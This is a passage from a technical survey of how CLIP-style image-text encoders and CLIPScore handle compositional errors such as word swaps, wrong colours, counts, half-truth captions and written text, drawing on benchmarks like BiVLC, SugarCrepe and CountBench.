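BiVLC introduces a new clue, because one picture in each item is a photograph and the other is generated. To test how well this clue alone would work, the researchers trained one classifier to recognise generated pictures and another to recognise machine-written captions. They then matched generated pictures with machine-written captions, and photographs with human-written ones. The picture classifier was always right, but the caption classifier was right only 57% of the time. Together they scored 74.6% on SugarCrepe, close to CLIP's 76.6%. On BiVLC they reached a text score of 66.7% but a group score of only 19.6%. A shortcut can therefore still produce a good text score, but it helps much less with the group score.

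On BiVLC's swap items, CLIP's group score is 49 out of 359, while guessing would give about 60. That gap is small enough to be luck. Its image score is 58, well below the 90 expected from guessing. CLIP often ranks the same picture first for both captions, and in BiVLC this tends to be the generated one. Across all BiVLC items, CLIP found the right picture 69% of the time when it was the photograph and 83% of the time when it was the generated picture. Mixing photographs with generated pictures could therefore explain part of the low image score. But Winoground uses only stock photographs, and CLIP's image score there is also far below chance.

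### How current encoders score

Dual encoders have improved a good deal on one-way tests. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) reports SugarCrepe accuracies of 81.0% for CLIP, 84.4% for SigLIP 2 and 88.2% for Perception Encoder, a newer family from Meta. Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal language model (one that also accepts pictures), gets 94.7% when the score is its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. These figures can be compared with one another but not with those in other papers. The same CLIP model averages 73% if SugarCrepe's categories count equally and 76.6% if its items do, and neither average matches the 81.0% reported here.

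The improvement largely disappears on two-way swaps. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and a Perception Encoder of similar size on both benchmarks.

| | SugarCrepe, all | SugarCrepe, swaps | BiVLC group, replacements | BiVLC group, additions | BiVLC group, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
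| CLIP | 73.0 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 13.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 84.4 | 76.8 | 64.8 | 46.3 | 13.4 |

Perception Encoder gains more than 13 points on SugarCrepe's swaps but nothing on BiVLC's. It improves on replacements and additions in both tests. Someone who looked only at SugarCrepe's one-way results would conclude that the newer encoder had learned a fair amount about binding.

SigLIP 2 can be much better at choosing the right caption for a picture than the right picture for a caption. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025) collected 427 pairs of captions with exactly the same words, each caption with its own picture. The largest SigLIP 2 model chose the right caption for both pictures in 75.4% of pairs (the text score), the right picture for both captions in 9.1% (the image score), and got all four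 choices right in 8.2% (the group score). To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the first caption scores 0.20 with its own picture and 0.24 with the other one, while the second caption scores 0.18 with the first picture and 0.26 with its own. The right caption scores 0.02 higher for each picture, but both captions score higher with the second picture, so the first caption retrieves the wrong one. The arrangement of the words moves the scores in the right direction, but by less than the pictures' scores differ for other reasons.

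Even the 75.4% may be inflated, because these pairs come from a collection that matches photographs with generated pictures, so the clue that the BiVLC classifiers exploited is available here too. In computer-rendered scenes without that clue, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder have average group scores between 1% and 9%.

A multimodal language model can be trained further to produce one vector per input, so that its vectors can be compared as CLIP's are. *MLLMCLIP* (2026) compares these embedding versions with the ordinary models on SugarCrepe. The ordinary models, which are given the picture and both captions in a multiple-choice question, score consistently high, and the embedding versions score much lower. The paper concludes that training for embeddings weakens the handling of composition, whichever model one starts from. The comparison isn't quite even, because a model given both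 captions together can also use the text clues that the 2025 audit found in SugarCrepe.

Better SugarCrepe scores may also reflect better recognition of single facts, which is simpler than composition. Gandhi and colleagues took captions with several facts and tested each fact twice, once in a short sentence such as "There is a dark brown sofa" and once in the full caption, replacing the same word each time. They balanced the items so that three text-only models scored at chance, although the experience with SugarCrepe suggests that other models might still find clues in the text. CLIP was right on 69.5% of the short sentences and lost only about 2% of that accuracy in the full captions. SigLIP 2 was right on 74.2% and lost about 3%, and Perception Encoder was right on 75.7% and lost nothing. So when one word is wrong, the encoders make most of their errors even on a single fact, and their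 main difficulty is recognising whether that fact is true of the picture.

Swaps differ from other errors because every word in the false caption fits something in the picture. Lo measured the distance between the vectors of the true and false captions for SugarCrepe items in 14 dual encoders. This distance limits how far the two scores can differ, whatever the picture. When averaged over each kind of error, it had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, and swaps had the smallest distance and the lowest accuracy. Averages over a handful of categories hide a lot of variation between items, but the result suggests that swaps are hard because of the encoders and not because of a few badly made questions.

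The BiVLC swaps are also solvable. VQAScore passes the picture and the caption together through a model with 11 billion parameters and takes the probability of "yes" as its score. It reaches a group score of 56.8% on these swaps with an image encoder from CLIP. The general-purpose dual encoders do no better than chance on two-way swaps. CLIP and Perception Encoder were tested on BiVLC, and SigLIP 2 on the 427 similar pairs. Miranda and colleagues report that further training with generated wrong captions and pictures raises CLIP to 27.9% on the BiVLC swaps and Perception Encoder to 43.7%, which is above chance but below VQAScore. The original claim therefore holds for swap errors tested in both directions, at least for encoders without such training. CLIP's low totals on Winoground are partly due to other difficulties, and its errors on replaced words are mostly failures to recognise a single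 fact.

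## Which mistakes in a caption does the score miss?

CLIP recognises some kinds of fact much better than others, so the chance that its score catches a mistake depends heavily on the kind of word that is wrong.

In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2024) tested which caption mistakes are missed by CLIPScore and two other metrics that judge a caption from the picture alone, PAC-S and UMIC. PAC-S also builds on CLIP, while UMIC was trained to judge captions.

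### One wrong answer

Ahmadi and Agrawal used questions and answers about pictures to make captions with exactly one error. If the question is "What color is the grass?" and the answer is "brown", the true caption is "the color of the grass is brown". For the false caption, a model supplied a wrong answer, such as "green". The captions differ only in the answer, and a good metric should score the true one higher.

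CLIPScore scored the wrong caption at least as high as the true one in 46.34% of 38,383 pairs. Random guessing would be wrong in 50% of pairs, and people were wrong in 15.4%.

The human errors suggest that some of the pairs are unfair, perhaps because the picture doesn't show which answer is right or because the "wrong" answer is arguably right. Unfair pairs can't explain most of CLIPScore's errors, though. Even if CLIPScore failed on every pair that people got wrong, it would still fail on about 37% of the rest.

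### Wrong objects and other wrong words

CLIPScore looks far better on FOIL, a test in which the wrong word is always the name of an object. Each false caption in FOIL is a human caption of a COCO picture with one noun phrase replaced by a plausible but wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Hessel and colleagues drew one true and one false caption for each of 32,000 pictures, and CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of cases. Choosing by length was right 50.2% of the time, about the same as chance.

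Metrics that compare a caption with human-written ones scored below CLIPScore's 87% when they had only one human caption to compare with. SPICE reached 75.5%, and BLEU-4, which counts shared word sequences, reached 66.5%. With four human captions, some of them overtook CLIPScore. Human agreement on FOIL was estimated at about 92%, but on a harder version of the task, in which a person sees a single caption and decides whether it is right. CLIPScore only had to pick the better of two captions, so the gap between it and people is wider than the difference between 87% and 92%.

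Both tests change one thing in a caption, yet CLIPScore is right 54% of the time on one and 87% on the other. The kind of word changed probably explains much of this gap. In Ahmadi and Agrawal's results by question type, CLIPScore did worse on questions about colour, number, time and brand than on questions about sports and animals. The difference was similar but smaller on SugarCrepe, where CLIP caught 91% of replaced objects and 80% of replaced attributes.

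The results by question type are weaker evidence than the overall 46.34%. The overall figure comes from comparing each wrong caption with the true caption for the same picture and question, so only the answer varies. Different question types also have different pictures, wording and wrong answers. A wrong sport may be further from the truth than a wrong number, which would make it easier for any scorer to reject.

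Scores also tend to be higher for some subjects than for others. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) scored COCO pictures of one prominent object against captions such as "There is a dog". Animals scored highest, followed by vehicles and then people, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the object. A high score for a caption about an animal therefore needn't mean that CLIP is better at detecting factual errors about animals.

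Kargi and colleagues sorted the parts of 16 benchmarks by the skill each part tests, then averaged CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right caption. Accuracy was 65.0% for recognising objects, 53.4% for recognising attributes and 34.3% for counting. This order fits the other results, but the benchmarks offer different numbers of wrong captions per picture. The chance level therefore differs between skills, which may explain part of the gap between objects and counting.

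### Nonsense that names something in the picture

In another experiment, Ahmadi and Agrawal compared 23,841 sets of four versions of a caption. The first version had the true answer, and the second had a plausible but wrong answer. The third used the name of an object in the picture as the answer, whether or not it made sense, and the fourth used a random answer. The examples in the table assume a photograph of a giraffe on brown grass.

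| Answer | Example: "the color of the grass is ..." | Fits the question | Fits something in the picture | Mean CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | brown | yes | yes | 0.501 |
| Plausible but wrong | green | yes | no | 0.474 |
| Object from the picture | giraffe | no | yes | 0.526 |
| Random | teaspoon | usually not | usually not | 0.458 |

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so these values correspond to average cosines of about 0.20 for the true captions and about 0.19 for the plausible but wrong ones.

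The nonsensical caption about the giraffe scores higher on average than the true one. The additive scorer would do the same, because "giraffe" matches the picture more strongly than "brown" and the rest of the caption is the same. Averaging the rows in pairs separates the effect of fitting the picture from the effect of fitting the question. Answers that fit something in the picture average 0.514 and the others 0.466. Answers that fit the question average 0.488 and the others 0.492, so whether the caption makes sense hardly affects the score.

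Ahmadi and Agrawal distinguish two kinds of mistake. In a visual grounding error, the detail is plausible but not true of the picture, as with "green". In an implausibility error, the caption makes no sense regardless of the picture, as with "giraffe". They conclude that the metrics are strongly sensitive to visual grounding errors but have only limited sensitivity to implausibility errors. This seems to contradict their finding that CLIPScore fails to reject a wrong answer in 46% of pairs.

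The two findings are compatible because "sensitive" describes average scores, and only in comparison with implausibility errors. A plausible wrong answer lowers the average score by 0.027, whereas an implausible one that names a visible object raises it by 0.025. But 0.027 is a small gap, and individual pairs vary around it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the score difference between the true and wrong captions is normally distributed across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The wrong caption would then score higher in about 29% of pairs.

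To produce 46% errors with the same average gap, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.29, more than half of the average score. That is hard to believe for two captions that differ in one answer. So the wrong answers in the first experiment were probably closer to the truth than those in the second, at least as CLIP measures closeness.

A gap of 0.027 is small, about 5% of the true caption's score. Agarwal and colleagues found that flipping pictures vertically, with the captions unchanged, raised CLIPScore and four other metrics by about 6% to 8%. For objects other than people, adding "expensive" to the caption lowered CLIPScore by about 6%, and adding "cheap" raised it by about 2%. Human judges found both versions acceptable in 467 of 480 pairs from these and similar tests. An upside-down picture or an adjective that the picture can't confirm may therefore change the score as much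 as a wrong fact does.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that "American" and "European" raised CLIPScore by about 1%, while "African" lowered it by about 7%. They had considered whether the score might reasonably fall for any adjective that the picture can't confirm, but then "American bed" and "African bed" should lose about the same amount for the same picture of a bed. Some words therefore raise or lower the score for reasons that have little to do with the picture, which adds to the variation between pairs.

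### Size, number, order and negation

Ahmadi and Agrawal also found that scores from all three metrics vary with the size of the objects a caption names. CLIPScore and PAC-S scores vary with how often the caption mentions objects in the picture, too. Two true captions can therefore get different scores, depending on which objects they mention and how often.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted pictures into seven bands according to how much space the main object takes up, and used the same simple captions throughout. Scores were highest when the object covered 50% to 70% of the picture and fell on either side, so a bigger object doesn't always give a higher score. On COCO, metrics that compare vectors, as CLIPScore does, gave the smallest and largest objects scores about 6% to 9% lower than the middle ones. Blurring the pictures changed the scores much less, so lost detail can't be the main reason.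 The bands contain different pictures, so this comparison is less strict than the one with flipped pictures.

Ahmadi and Agrawal report that CLIPScore and PAC-S are largely insensitive to the structure of a caption. In ARO's word-order tests, however, CLIP scored the original caption highest out of five versions two to three times as often as expected by chance. Both results can hold because a ranking counts any difference, however small. If a caption scores 0.500 and its shuffled version scores 0.497, the original ranks higher, but someone looking only at the two scores would think the captions were equally good. When people use the score to measure caption quality, the size of the drop matters more than its direction.

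All three metrics, including UMIC, handled negation poorly. The caption "there is no dog" is wrong for a photograph of a dog, but it names what the photograph contains, so a scorer that looks for matching words will tend to score it highly. In the breakdown by Kargi and colleagues, CLIP chose the right caption for 30.6% of the items on NegBench, a test of negation and absence. No version of CLIP they compared, including many with further training, got above 38%.

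### A false detail after a true one

An addition error inserts a wrong detail but keeps every detail that matches the picture, whereas a substitution replaces one of them. Hessel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people often preferred a correct caption to a more specific one, so a metric that agrees with people should give the caption with the added error a lower score.

Kargi and colleagues built their half-truth test to measure whether CLIP does this. A language model, given only the text, split captions into entities, such as "a brown horse", and relations, such as "person riding horse". It then changed one part of each to make a false version, such as "a white horse". Each half-truth joins one true entity, the anchor, to the false version of another entity or a relation from the same caption.

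A model that can't see the picture will sometimes write a "false" detail that is true. Kargi and colleagues audited 1,000 training details generated this way, and an automatic checker flagged 246 as true. The checker agreed with human labels in only 56% of relation cases. So for the test, they screened the details with two models that can see the picture, then checked every candidate by hand and threw out any that were true or ambiguous. The current version of the paper has 1,437 checked comparisons, and its figures differ from those in earlier versions.

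Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, wrote the false details for COCO pictures. Qwen also wrote them for CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. The table shows how often CLIP scored the anchor higher than the half-truth.

| Pictures and writer of the false details | Comparisons | All (%) | False entity added (%) | False relation added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Qwen | 509 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 27.8 |
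| COCO, Mistral | 454 | 28.6 | 34.5 | 21.3 |
| CC3M, Qwen | 474 | 36.1 | 46.6 | 24.2 |
| Chance | | 50 | 50 | 50 |

CLIP preferred the half-truth, a correct short description with a false detail added, about twice as often as the correct description alone. Kargi and colleagues compare this to the conjunction fallacy, the human tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a part of it. In the conjunction fallacy, however, the added detail may well be true.

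The way the test builds its phrases can explain the low figures for relations. The half-truth joins the anchor and the false relation with "and", so "elephants" becomes something like "elephants and elephants away from the log". The elephants in the picture are near the log, so "away from" makes the phrase false, but the phrase also names the log, which is visible, and repeats the elephants. All the relation items either change the relation or swap the two participants, so they all name a second object that the true caption also mentions. A scorer that counted visible objects and ignored relations would prefer the half-truth nearly every time.

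The relation results therefore show that naming another visible object usually raises the score more than the wrong relation lowers it. They don't show that a false relation itself raises the score. The entity items are a cleaner test, because most of them add an object that isn't in the picture. Of the 254 entity items for COCO with Qwen, 195 add a wrong object and the other 59 add a visible object with a wrong attribute, such as "a blue car" when the car is red. CLIP's 40.2% on the entity items is still below chance.

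A scorer could also do well on this test by always giving the shorter text the higher score. To check for this, Kargi and colleagues added a true extension of the anchor and counted how often it scored above the anchor while the anchor scored above the half-truth. Three random scores fall into this order one time in six, or 16.7%. On COCO with Qwen's details, CLIP's scores did so in 18.9% of cases (26.0% for entities and 11.8% for relations). CLIP scored the anchor above the false relation in 27.8% of cases, but in more than half of those, adding the true relation didn't raise the score either. Some of these few successes probably came from favoring shorter text. CS-CLIP, a version of CLIP that Kargi and colleagues trained on false details of this kind, does much better on both measures.

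### Related and unrelated additions

The opposite bias is also possible. The anchors are short phrases like "a dog", while CLIP learned from whole captions, so it might give a higher score to almost any longer text. A test in *SPECS* (2025), which proposes a metric for long captions, is evidence against a general bias of this kind. The test takes 7,805 pictures with ten captions each, splits the captions into small pieces that each add at least one visual detail, and measures how the score changes when a caption grows by one piece.

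Adding a true detail to a caption raised CLIP's score in 62.6% of cases, while adding a random detail from another picture's caption lowered it in 68.3%, so CLIP doesn't simply give longer captions higher scores. The results are still poor for such an easy task, since the score did not fall for nearly a third of the unrelated details and did not rise for more than a third of the true ones.

SigLIP more often lowered a caption's score when a random detail was added (76.3%), but less often raised it when a true detail was added (58.6%). A scorer that always favored the shorter caption would get 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so some of SigLIP's advantage on wrong details must come from a stronger bias toward shorter captions.

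A false detail raised CLIP's score, or left it unchanged, in 66% of the half-truths on COCO with Qwen's details, but in only 32% of the cases with random details. The two tests use different pictures and starting texts, so the difference could have several causes. The most likely is that Qwen's details are plausible. The additive scorer would behave the same way, because a false word raises the scorer's cosine once the word's support from the picture exceeds a little under half the average support of the true words. "Zebras" could easily pass this threshold for a photograph of elephants on a savanna, because the landscape gives the word some support. "Fringed edges", taken from the description of a blanket, would probably fall below it.

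### When the score rises but the rank falls

Kargi and colleagues present half-truths as a problem for search, where a user starts with "a dog" and then refines the query to "a dog on a skateboard". But their test compares two captions for one picture, while a search compares many pictures for one query. A model can therefore fail the test and still rank the pictures correctly.

True details help CLIP find the right picture, but extra length alone doesn't. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) used CLIPScore to score each description against 5,000 COCO pictures and noted the rank of the picture it belonged to, with 1 being the best. The average rank was 26.8 for a single human caption. It improved to 12.2 for descriptions that combined the details of all five human captions, and worsened to 34.2 for a wordier version of the single caption with no new information.

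They then took 37 of the combined descriptions, which they had checked by hand for errors, and had a language model change one detail in each so that it contradicted the original. The average rank of the right picture worsened from 17.1 to 30.9. This is evidence that CLIP's score does respond to a wrong detail, even in a long caption. The evidence is limited because 37 is a small sample and a few large drops can dominate an average rank. The language model also replaced details rather than adding them, and an average rank of 31 out of 5,000 is still in the top 1%.

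Adding a false detail to a caption can raise a photograph's score and still lower its rank. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn scores 0.24 with "a dog" and 0.26 with "a dog on a skateboard". A second photograph, which does show a dog on a skateboard, scores 0.23 with the short caption and 0.32 with the long one. The false detail raises the first photograph's score by 0.02, which counts as a failure on the half-truth test. But the second photograph's score rises by 0.09, so a search for the long caption correctly ranks it first.

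The half-truth results therefore matter most for uses that compare captions for the same picture or apply a fixed cut-off. A caption metric would score the false caption "a dog on a skateboard" above the correct caption "a dog" for the lawn photograph. A data filter with a cut-off of 0.25 would reject the photograph with its correct caption and keep it with the false one.

Long captions give a model more chances to add a false detail, and CLIPScore agrees with people less well on them. For short captions in Flickr8K-Expert, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.512, against 0.308 for BLEU-4. For long captions, *SPECS* cites correlations of 0.17 for CLIPScore and 0.27 for BLEU-4, so BLEU-4 did better. Part of the drop may be due to caption length rather than missed details, because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, including the start and end markers, and many long captions exceed that.

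## Why are colours, numbers, times and brands hard?

Bag-of-words behaviour directly explains swap errors, since the two captions contain the same words, but it only partly explains substitution errors. If the grass in a photograph is brown, changing "brown" to "green" in the caption replaces a word that matches the picture with one that should match it less, so even a scorer that only adds up words should give the new caption a lower score. Something else must also go wrong for "green" to score as high as "brown".

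### When a wrong word costs nothing

In the additive scorer, words shared by the true and false captions add the same amount to both scores. The scorer therefore misses the error whenever the picture supports the wrong word, "green", at least as strongly as the correct word, "brown".

One possible reason is that the picture supports both the right word and the wrong one only weakly, so small accidents decide which scores higher. Results from Gandhi and colleagues point this way, since dual encoders got only 70% to 76% of single facts right even when the caption stated nothing else. The picture's vector may still contain the fact, but in a form that the word's own vector doesn't match. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports that linear probes can recover the colours of objects from CLIP's picture vectors.

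The wrong word may also be true of something else in the picture. Ahmadi and Agrawal took their wrong answers from a question-answering model that was given the picture, and such models tend to name things that are in it. Their example is a person in yellow trousers near a red car. Asked for the colour of the trousers, the model might answer "red", and the car then supports the false caption as strongly as the trousers support the true one. Bag-of-words behaviour does explain the missed substitution here, because the scorer doesn't track which object is red.

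In the additive scorer, words shared by two captions for the same picture cancel, so they can't make the wrong caption win. They matter when someone reads a single score or applies a cut-off. For a picture captioned "A dog is playing with frisbee", the word map of Zhao and colleagues gives most of the importance to "dog" and "frisbee". Ahmadi and Agrawal found that the average CLIPScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.449 for captions naming one visible object to 0.512 for two and 0.561 for three. A caption that names three objects and gets one colour wrong can probably outscore a correct caption that names one object.

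In real CLIP, the shared words can also affect the comparison, because the text encoder mixes all the words into one vector. That may be why "white horse" scored almost the same as "horse" for a horse that wasn't white.

### Colour

Pictures with only two colours show whether CLIP can recognise colours at all. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) generated 440,000 pictures of a plain shape, such as a triangle, on a plain background of another colour, using eleven colours in total. They completed the sentence "The color of the object is ..." with each colour name and recorded which version CLIP scored highest.

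| Shape | Background | Answer is the shape's colour (%) | Answer is the background's colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | Coloured | 83.4 | 16.5 |
| Coloured | Black, white or grey | 92.9 | 4.6 |
| Black, white or grey | Black, white or grey | 73.7 | 24.9 |
| Black, white or grey | Coloured | 0.2 | 99.8 |

In every row, fewer than 3% of the answers were colours absent from the picture. So for large, flat areas of colour, the picture's vector matches the right colour words well, and weak evidence in that vector can't be the general reason why CLIP misses wrong colours.

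When the shape and the background were both coloured, CLIP's answer also depended on the question. It picked the shape's colour in 83% of cases when asked about the object, and the background's colour in 81% when asked about the background, so it must have answered both questions correctly for at least 64% of these pictures. A strict bag-of-words scorer would give the same colour both times. CLIP can therefore link a colour to "object" or "background" to some degree, perhaps because web captions often contain phrases like "on a blue background".

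In the last row, CLIP almost always answers "blue" for a grey triangle on a blue background, even when the question is about the triangle. Words for colours like grey are not rare. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found "black" in 3.2% and "white" in 3% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large web collection used to train open copies of CLIP. Arias and colleagues suspect that black, white and grey are so common as backgrounds that CLIP doesn't learn to treat them as colours. If photographs follow the same pattern, CLIP might score "a green dog" above "a white dog" for a white dog on a lawn, but the test used only flat shapes.

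Two objects of the same kind are harder for CLIP than a shape and its background. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, placed photographs of two fruits or vegetables, such as a lemon and an eggplant, side by side on a white background. CLIP had to complete "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ..." with one of five colours. It was almost always right when there was a single object, but with two its accuracy fell below the chance level of 20%. In about 80% of the two-object cases it gave the other object's colour, such as purple for the lemon.

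Yamada and colleagues call this the concept association bias. CLIP rejects the lemon's usual colour, so the bias is not a preference for usual colours. In their explanation, the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, so adding "purple" helps account for the eggplant as well.

The additive scorer reproduces this bias once its vectors have a fixed length. Suppose the picture's vector and each word vector have length one, and lemon shape, yellow, eggplant shape and purple are four directions at right angles. The picture's vector points equally along all four. "Yellow" and "purple" each point along their own direction, but "lemon" points halfway between lemon shape and yellow because lemons are usually yellow.

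| Caption | Inner product with the picture | Length of the caption's vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow lemon | 1.21 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| purple lemon | 1.21 | 1.41 | 0.85 |

The picture supports "yellow lemon" and "purple lemon" equally. But "lemon" already contributes yellow, so adding "yellow" makes the caption's vector longer without covering more of the picture, and dividing by the length lowers the cosine. "Purple lemon" covers three of the four directions and scores higher, so a bag of words can be wrong far more often than a coin toss.

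The same arithmetic predicts a tie when the colours are unusual. If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, "lemon" accounts for neither colour, and "red lemon" and "green lemon" both get a cosine of 0.60. Yamada and colleagues tested this with pictures from an image generator. CLIP named the colour of a single unusually coloured object in 80% of cases, but with two objects it chose between their colours almost at random.

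Photographs show a similar pattern, though less cleanly. Yamada and colleagues drew 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from VQA-v2, a large set of questions about photographs, and judged by eye that roughly 50 fitted the bias. For example, CLIP answered "black" for a banana in front of black-and-white portraits. Most photographs contain many colours, so some of these matches are probably coincidences. The other half of the mistakes need a different explanation, possibly weak evidence from small or badly lit objects. *Unveiling Glitches* (Ranjan, Wen and Bhat, 2024) gives one more example of the bias, in which a man's orange boots apparently led CLIP to prefer a caption about a girl in an orange shirt. However, the two captions differ in much more than the colour.

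One result seems to show directly that CLIP can't tell colours apart. For *Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Map Control of Diffusion Models* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues generated pictures of two coloured objects, such as a blue car and an orange bench, and selected 100 in which every human judge found both objects correct. For each of the 200 objects, they compared CLIP's score for a phrase like "a blue car" with its scores for the same phrase in ten other colours. The right colour scored highest for only 43% of the objects, against a chance level of 9%.

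Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP has poor colour discrimination, but the test may mostly have measured binding. A scorer that recognised both colours perfectly and then guessed which belonged to the car would be right half the time, which is close to the 43%. Together with the results on flat shapes and single fruits, this suggests that CLIP usually recognises colours that are easy to see, except for black, white and grey, and that it misses a wrong colour in a caption mainly when something else in the picture has that colour.

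### Numbers

CLIP's training captions give it much less to learn from about numbers. Kamath and colleagues found number words in 8.8% of LAION-2B captions. After checking a sample of 100 by hand, they estimated that only 1.7% of all captions count something visible. The figure is 10.4% in COCO, where people were asked to describe pictures.

Kamath and colleagues explain the difference by how people communicate. Someone who posts a picture of six cats has little reason to count them, because readers rarely care whether there were six or seven, and "a group of cats" is easier to write. People mostly give an exact count when the number matters, as in a set of six spoons for sale.

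*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) describes the same shortage in more detail. Captions for more than six objects typically use "a group of" or "many". Digits and numbers above ten mostly appear in dates, times and addresses. The researchers filtered LAION-400M, a smaller collection of 400 million pairs, for captions whose number word matched the number of objects a detection program found in the picture. More than 158,000 captions with "two" passed, but only around 100 with "ten", or about one in four million pairs.

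They used these captions to build CountBench, a test with 540 pictures, 60 for each number from two to ten. For each picture, the model scores nine versions of the caption that differ only in the number, so chance accuracy is 11%. They then tried several ways of training CLIP (ViT-B/32) further. In some, each picture came with its true caption and a copy containing a wrong number, and an extra loss rewarded the model for scoring the true one higher.

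| Further training | Accuracy on CountBench (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 |
| Ordinary web captions | 32.9 |
| Plus checked counting captions, no wrong copies | 44.3 |
| Plus unchecked number captions, with wrong copies | 49.8 |
| Plus checked counting captions, with wrong copies | 75.9 |

Reliable counting captions help even without the extra loss, which supports the shortage explanation. But most of the gain required both reliable captions and training the model to reject wrong numbers. This training did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, which was 64.1% afterwards compared with 62.9% for the original CLIP.

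The 75.9% may overstate how well the improved model counts. Pictures with high counts in web data are often simple flat collections, such as rows of icons, and the model sometimes fails on grids whose layout is typical of another number, so it may have learned some layouts along with the numbers. The training also seems to work well only at a large scale. *CountCLIP* (2024) replicated it with 2,000 counting pictures instead of about 200,000 and batches of 5 pairs instead of 32,768, and raised accuracy from 27.5% to 28.9% at best.

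Kamath and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP trained on LAION, with each caption reduced to a number and a noun, such as "3 light bulbs". The six models they list scored between 23% and 64%. The five trained only on English captions scored at least 43%, compared with 32% for the original CLIP, but CountBench comes from LAION, so the models may have seen the test pictures in training. The shorter captions could also have helped by removing words that compete with the number, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Larger models and more data improved counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

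*Can CLIP Count Stars?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the vectors of nine CLIP models to study their trouble with numbers. Pictures with different numbers of circles had almost the same vector. Neighbouring number words, such as "three" and "four", had similar vectors, but their similarity to "fewer" and "more" did not change steadily as the numbers grew. "Zero" was the closest number word to both "fewer" and "more".

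The comparison with "fewer" and "more" is hard to interpret because neither word refers to a particular number. The result for pictures is more informative, although two pictures of scattered circles should have similar embeddings anyway. The score depends on whether the small remaining difference between them points in the same direction as the difference between the number words. The study doesn't measure this, and it covers only simple artificial pictures.

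Newer work on multimodal language models suggests that this link between seen quantities and number words is the weak part. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones on Go boards with at most 49 stones, and to count up to 99 characters in text. The model never gave the right number for boards with 50 or more stones. Yet it could often judge whether a board and a list of characters had the same number of items, and a linear probe on its vision part recovered the right count up to 120.

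This doesn't show that CLIP's picture vector contains the count. The probe checked each of the 361 board positions separately for a black stone and added up the results. CLIP discards its patch vectors and keeps a single vector, so its score has no separate results to add up. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), which used 10,800 artificial pictures, also found that vision encoders represent quantity in their early layers and that differences between models arise mainly in the language part, but it didn't test CLIP scores either.

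Captions that count objects are still scarce in the training data of encoders newer than the original CLIP. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes the training data of CLIP, SigLIP and similar encoders as giving essentially no supervision for number. This slightly overstates the shortage, given the 1.7% estimate for LAION-2B, but most of that 1.7% probably concerns two or three objects.

### Words written in the picture

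*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* reports a search for "nine hearts" with the original CLIP in which one result had eleven hearts and a printed "9". Some web captions repeat numbers written in the picture, so a printed digit can be better evidence for the word "nine" than nine objects are.

Arias and colleagues used a Stroop test to measure how strongly written words affect the score. When psychologists give this test to people, they show a colour name in ink of another colour and ask for the colour of the ink. Arias and colleagues had CLIP complete "The word is written in ... font" for pictures of a colour name on a white background. It chose the written word in 81% of cases and the colour of the letters in 17%. On coloured backgrounds it chose the written word in 60% of cases, the colour of the background in 38% and the colour of the letters in 2%.

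Changing the question had a limited effect, and the written word strongly influenced the score under every wording. CLIP chose the written word in 85% of cases with "The text says ...", where that is the right answer, and in 60% when the question was about the font. Arias and colleagues also found that units responding to a particular colour word become more common in the deeper layers of the image encoder.

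Some of CLIP's failure to name the ink colour may have nothing to do with reading, because the letters are thin and CLIP tends to name the colour of a large area rather than that of a small one. Even so, the image vector clearly contains what the text says. A caption with the wrong colour can score higher because a sign or label in the picture contains that colour's name, just as it can when another object has that colour.

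### Clocks, times of day and brands

Colour and number have their own tests, but none of these studies tested CLIP separately on clock faces, digital displays or logos. The most direct figures for times and brands come from Ahmadi and Agrawal, who averaged CLIPScore by question type.

On questions beginning "what time", true captions averaged 0.405 and wrong ones 0.469, the largest gap in favour of wrong captions for any question type. PAC-S and UMIC also scored the wrong captions higher. But on questions about animals, true captions averaged 0.544 and wrong ones 0.436.

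These averages don't show that CLIPScore rates a wrong time above the correct one for the same picture, because the true and wrong captions belong to different pictures. The true captions come from questions that the question-answering model got right, and the wrong ones from questions it got wrong. A question about the time may ask for the time on a clock or the time of day. If the model failed more often on clocks, more of the wrong captions would mention a clock that is visible in the picture, and naming a visible object raises the score. A caption such as "the time of day is afternoon" names no object, so it doesn't get this increase.

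The different meanings of "time" also make different demands on a model, so a single result for "time" would say little:

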